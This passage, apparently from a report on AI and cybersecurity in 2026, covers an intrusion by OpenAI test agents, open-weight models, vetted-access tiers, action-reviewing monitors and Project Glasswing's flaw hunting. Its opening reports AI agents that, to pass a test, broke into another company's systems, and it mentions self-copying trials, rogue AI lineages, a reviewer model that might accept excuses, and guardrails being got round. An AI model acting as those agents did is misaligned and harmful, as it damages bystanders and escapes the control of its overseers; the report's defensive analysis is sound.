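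The intrusion also shows that an AI can do serious harm without acquiring a new aim. The attacking AIs were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set. With the filters off and no honest way to succeed, they broke into another company's systems to improve their chances. An enforcer whose only aim was to remove rogue copies could harm bystanders in the same way.

The defenders could act with restraint because every important machine had an operator they could contact. OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down the model they ran on. A rogue lineage running on stolen computers would have no single operator who could do that.

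OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents like these, and wants companies to use AI more in their defence. It recommends that companies have AI agents constantly attack their systems to find weaknesses before somebody else does. These agents would use an attacker's methods, but with the consent of the owner of every machine they entered.

### Open models for every defender

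On 27 July the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants defenders to have models they can inspect, modify and run themselves. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the alliance asks governments to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says GLM-5.2 helped "contain the intrusion", though Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis.

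The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* counted 37 founding members of the alliance, with neither Z.ai nor OpenAI among them. Google and Anthropic were also missing, according to Tom's Hardware. The alliance argues that defenders need both open and closed models, along with clear rules against misuse. It does not want to abolish safeguards.

An open model is useful in an emergency because no provider can refuse a request or suspend an account, and the victim's data stays on its own systems. But SecurityBuzz's *Open Secure AI Alliance Targets Security Risks Exposed by Hugging Face Breach* points out that attackers can modify an open model too, and weaken its safeguards. GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face understand an attack, also spread to all eight simulated devices in most of Anthropic's self-copying trials, so it could run a rogue lineage.

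Hugging Face did not add to that danger by using GLM-5.2, since the weights were already public. Deciding whether to publish the weights of a more capable model is harder, because a company cannot take them back.

### Vetted access

The alternative is to keep guardrails for most people and loosen them for defenders whose identity and work a company has checked. OpenAI started such a scheme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). By May, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, verified defenders met fewer refusals, but OpenAI still blocked stealth, persistence, malware deployment, credential theft and unauthorised break-ins to third parties' systems. A hunter/killer AI would need several of these, so anyone building one would have to use an open model or persuade OpenAI to make an exception.

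In August OpenAI split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding cyber filters, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced work, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Such work includes combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login.

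The small difference between the ordinary version and Blue suggests that most of these refusals come from the model's training, which removing the outer filters doesn't change. But METR did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber filters, so a company can apparently let a model read attacks while it still refuses nearly all requests to build them. With this kind of access in July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2.

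Anthropic made a similar change in October, when its *Cyber Verification Program* went from one level of access to three. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access also covers attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, move to the third level, Specialized Access.

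| Option | Who can use it | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| Open model such as GLM-5.2 | Anyone with suitable machines | Whatever it can, since users can remove its safeguards |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Answers few requests for advanced attack work |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Vetted defenders | Answers nearly all such requests |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Vetted organisations and individuals | Helps with intrusions, malicious software and checking flaws |
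| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Vetted organisations | Helps with authorised attacks |

Vetting takes time, so a company that applies after an attack has begun may get access too late. It also gives a few AI companies a great deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A victim might have to ask for help from the company whose agents were attacking it.

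OpenAI lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products, which could help smaller businesses that have not gone through vetting themselves. But each additional user adds an account that an attacker might steal. The agents in July got into Hugging Face partly by using credentials its users had left exposed on the internet. A rogue AI that stole a vetted defender's login would gain access to a less restricted model. Since June, OpenAI has required approved users to have sign-in methods that resist phishing.

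Vetting checks who uses a model, not what the model does. It would not have prevented the July attack, because the user was OpenAI, but checking each action might have. OpenAI has a system in which another model reviews risky actions beforehand and can block them or ask a human. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack transcripts that OpenAI tested. An enforcer's owners could use a similar reviewer to make up for weaker refusals, though METR's experience suggests that they should test whether the reviewer accepts the enforcer's excuses.

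### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Defenders can also use an attack-capable model to find and repair flaws before any attack, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both.

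Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and required each to meet its security standards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not have safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and knew of no other developer that did. A week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, another model of the same class. The US government blocked its distribution that month, after reports that somebody had found a way round its cyber guardrails. This supports the case for vetting, since guardrails on a model open to everyone have to withstand anyone who tries to break them.

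Glasswing's partners have found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them. Schneier, who had also opposed beneficial worms, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

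Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the ledger went about three months without an update before Anthropic added more findings. Outsiders could not use it to follow Glasswing's progress for most of the summer.

Patching could make an enforcer unnecessary, because a rogue AI cannot spread through a flaw that no longer exists. When the software's owner does the patching, it also needs none of the four traits. But until a flaw that Mythos has found is repaired, a rogue AI of similar ability could find it too. Anthropic has since set aside $35 million in free use of its models for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Some of this will pay for patching and for ways to automate it. Maintainers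 still have to check that each patch works and does not break anything else. Users then have to install it, which many failed to do before Blaster.
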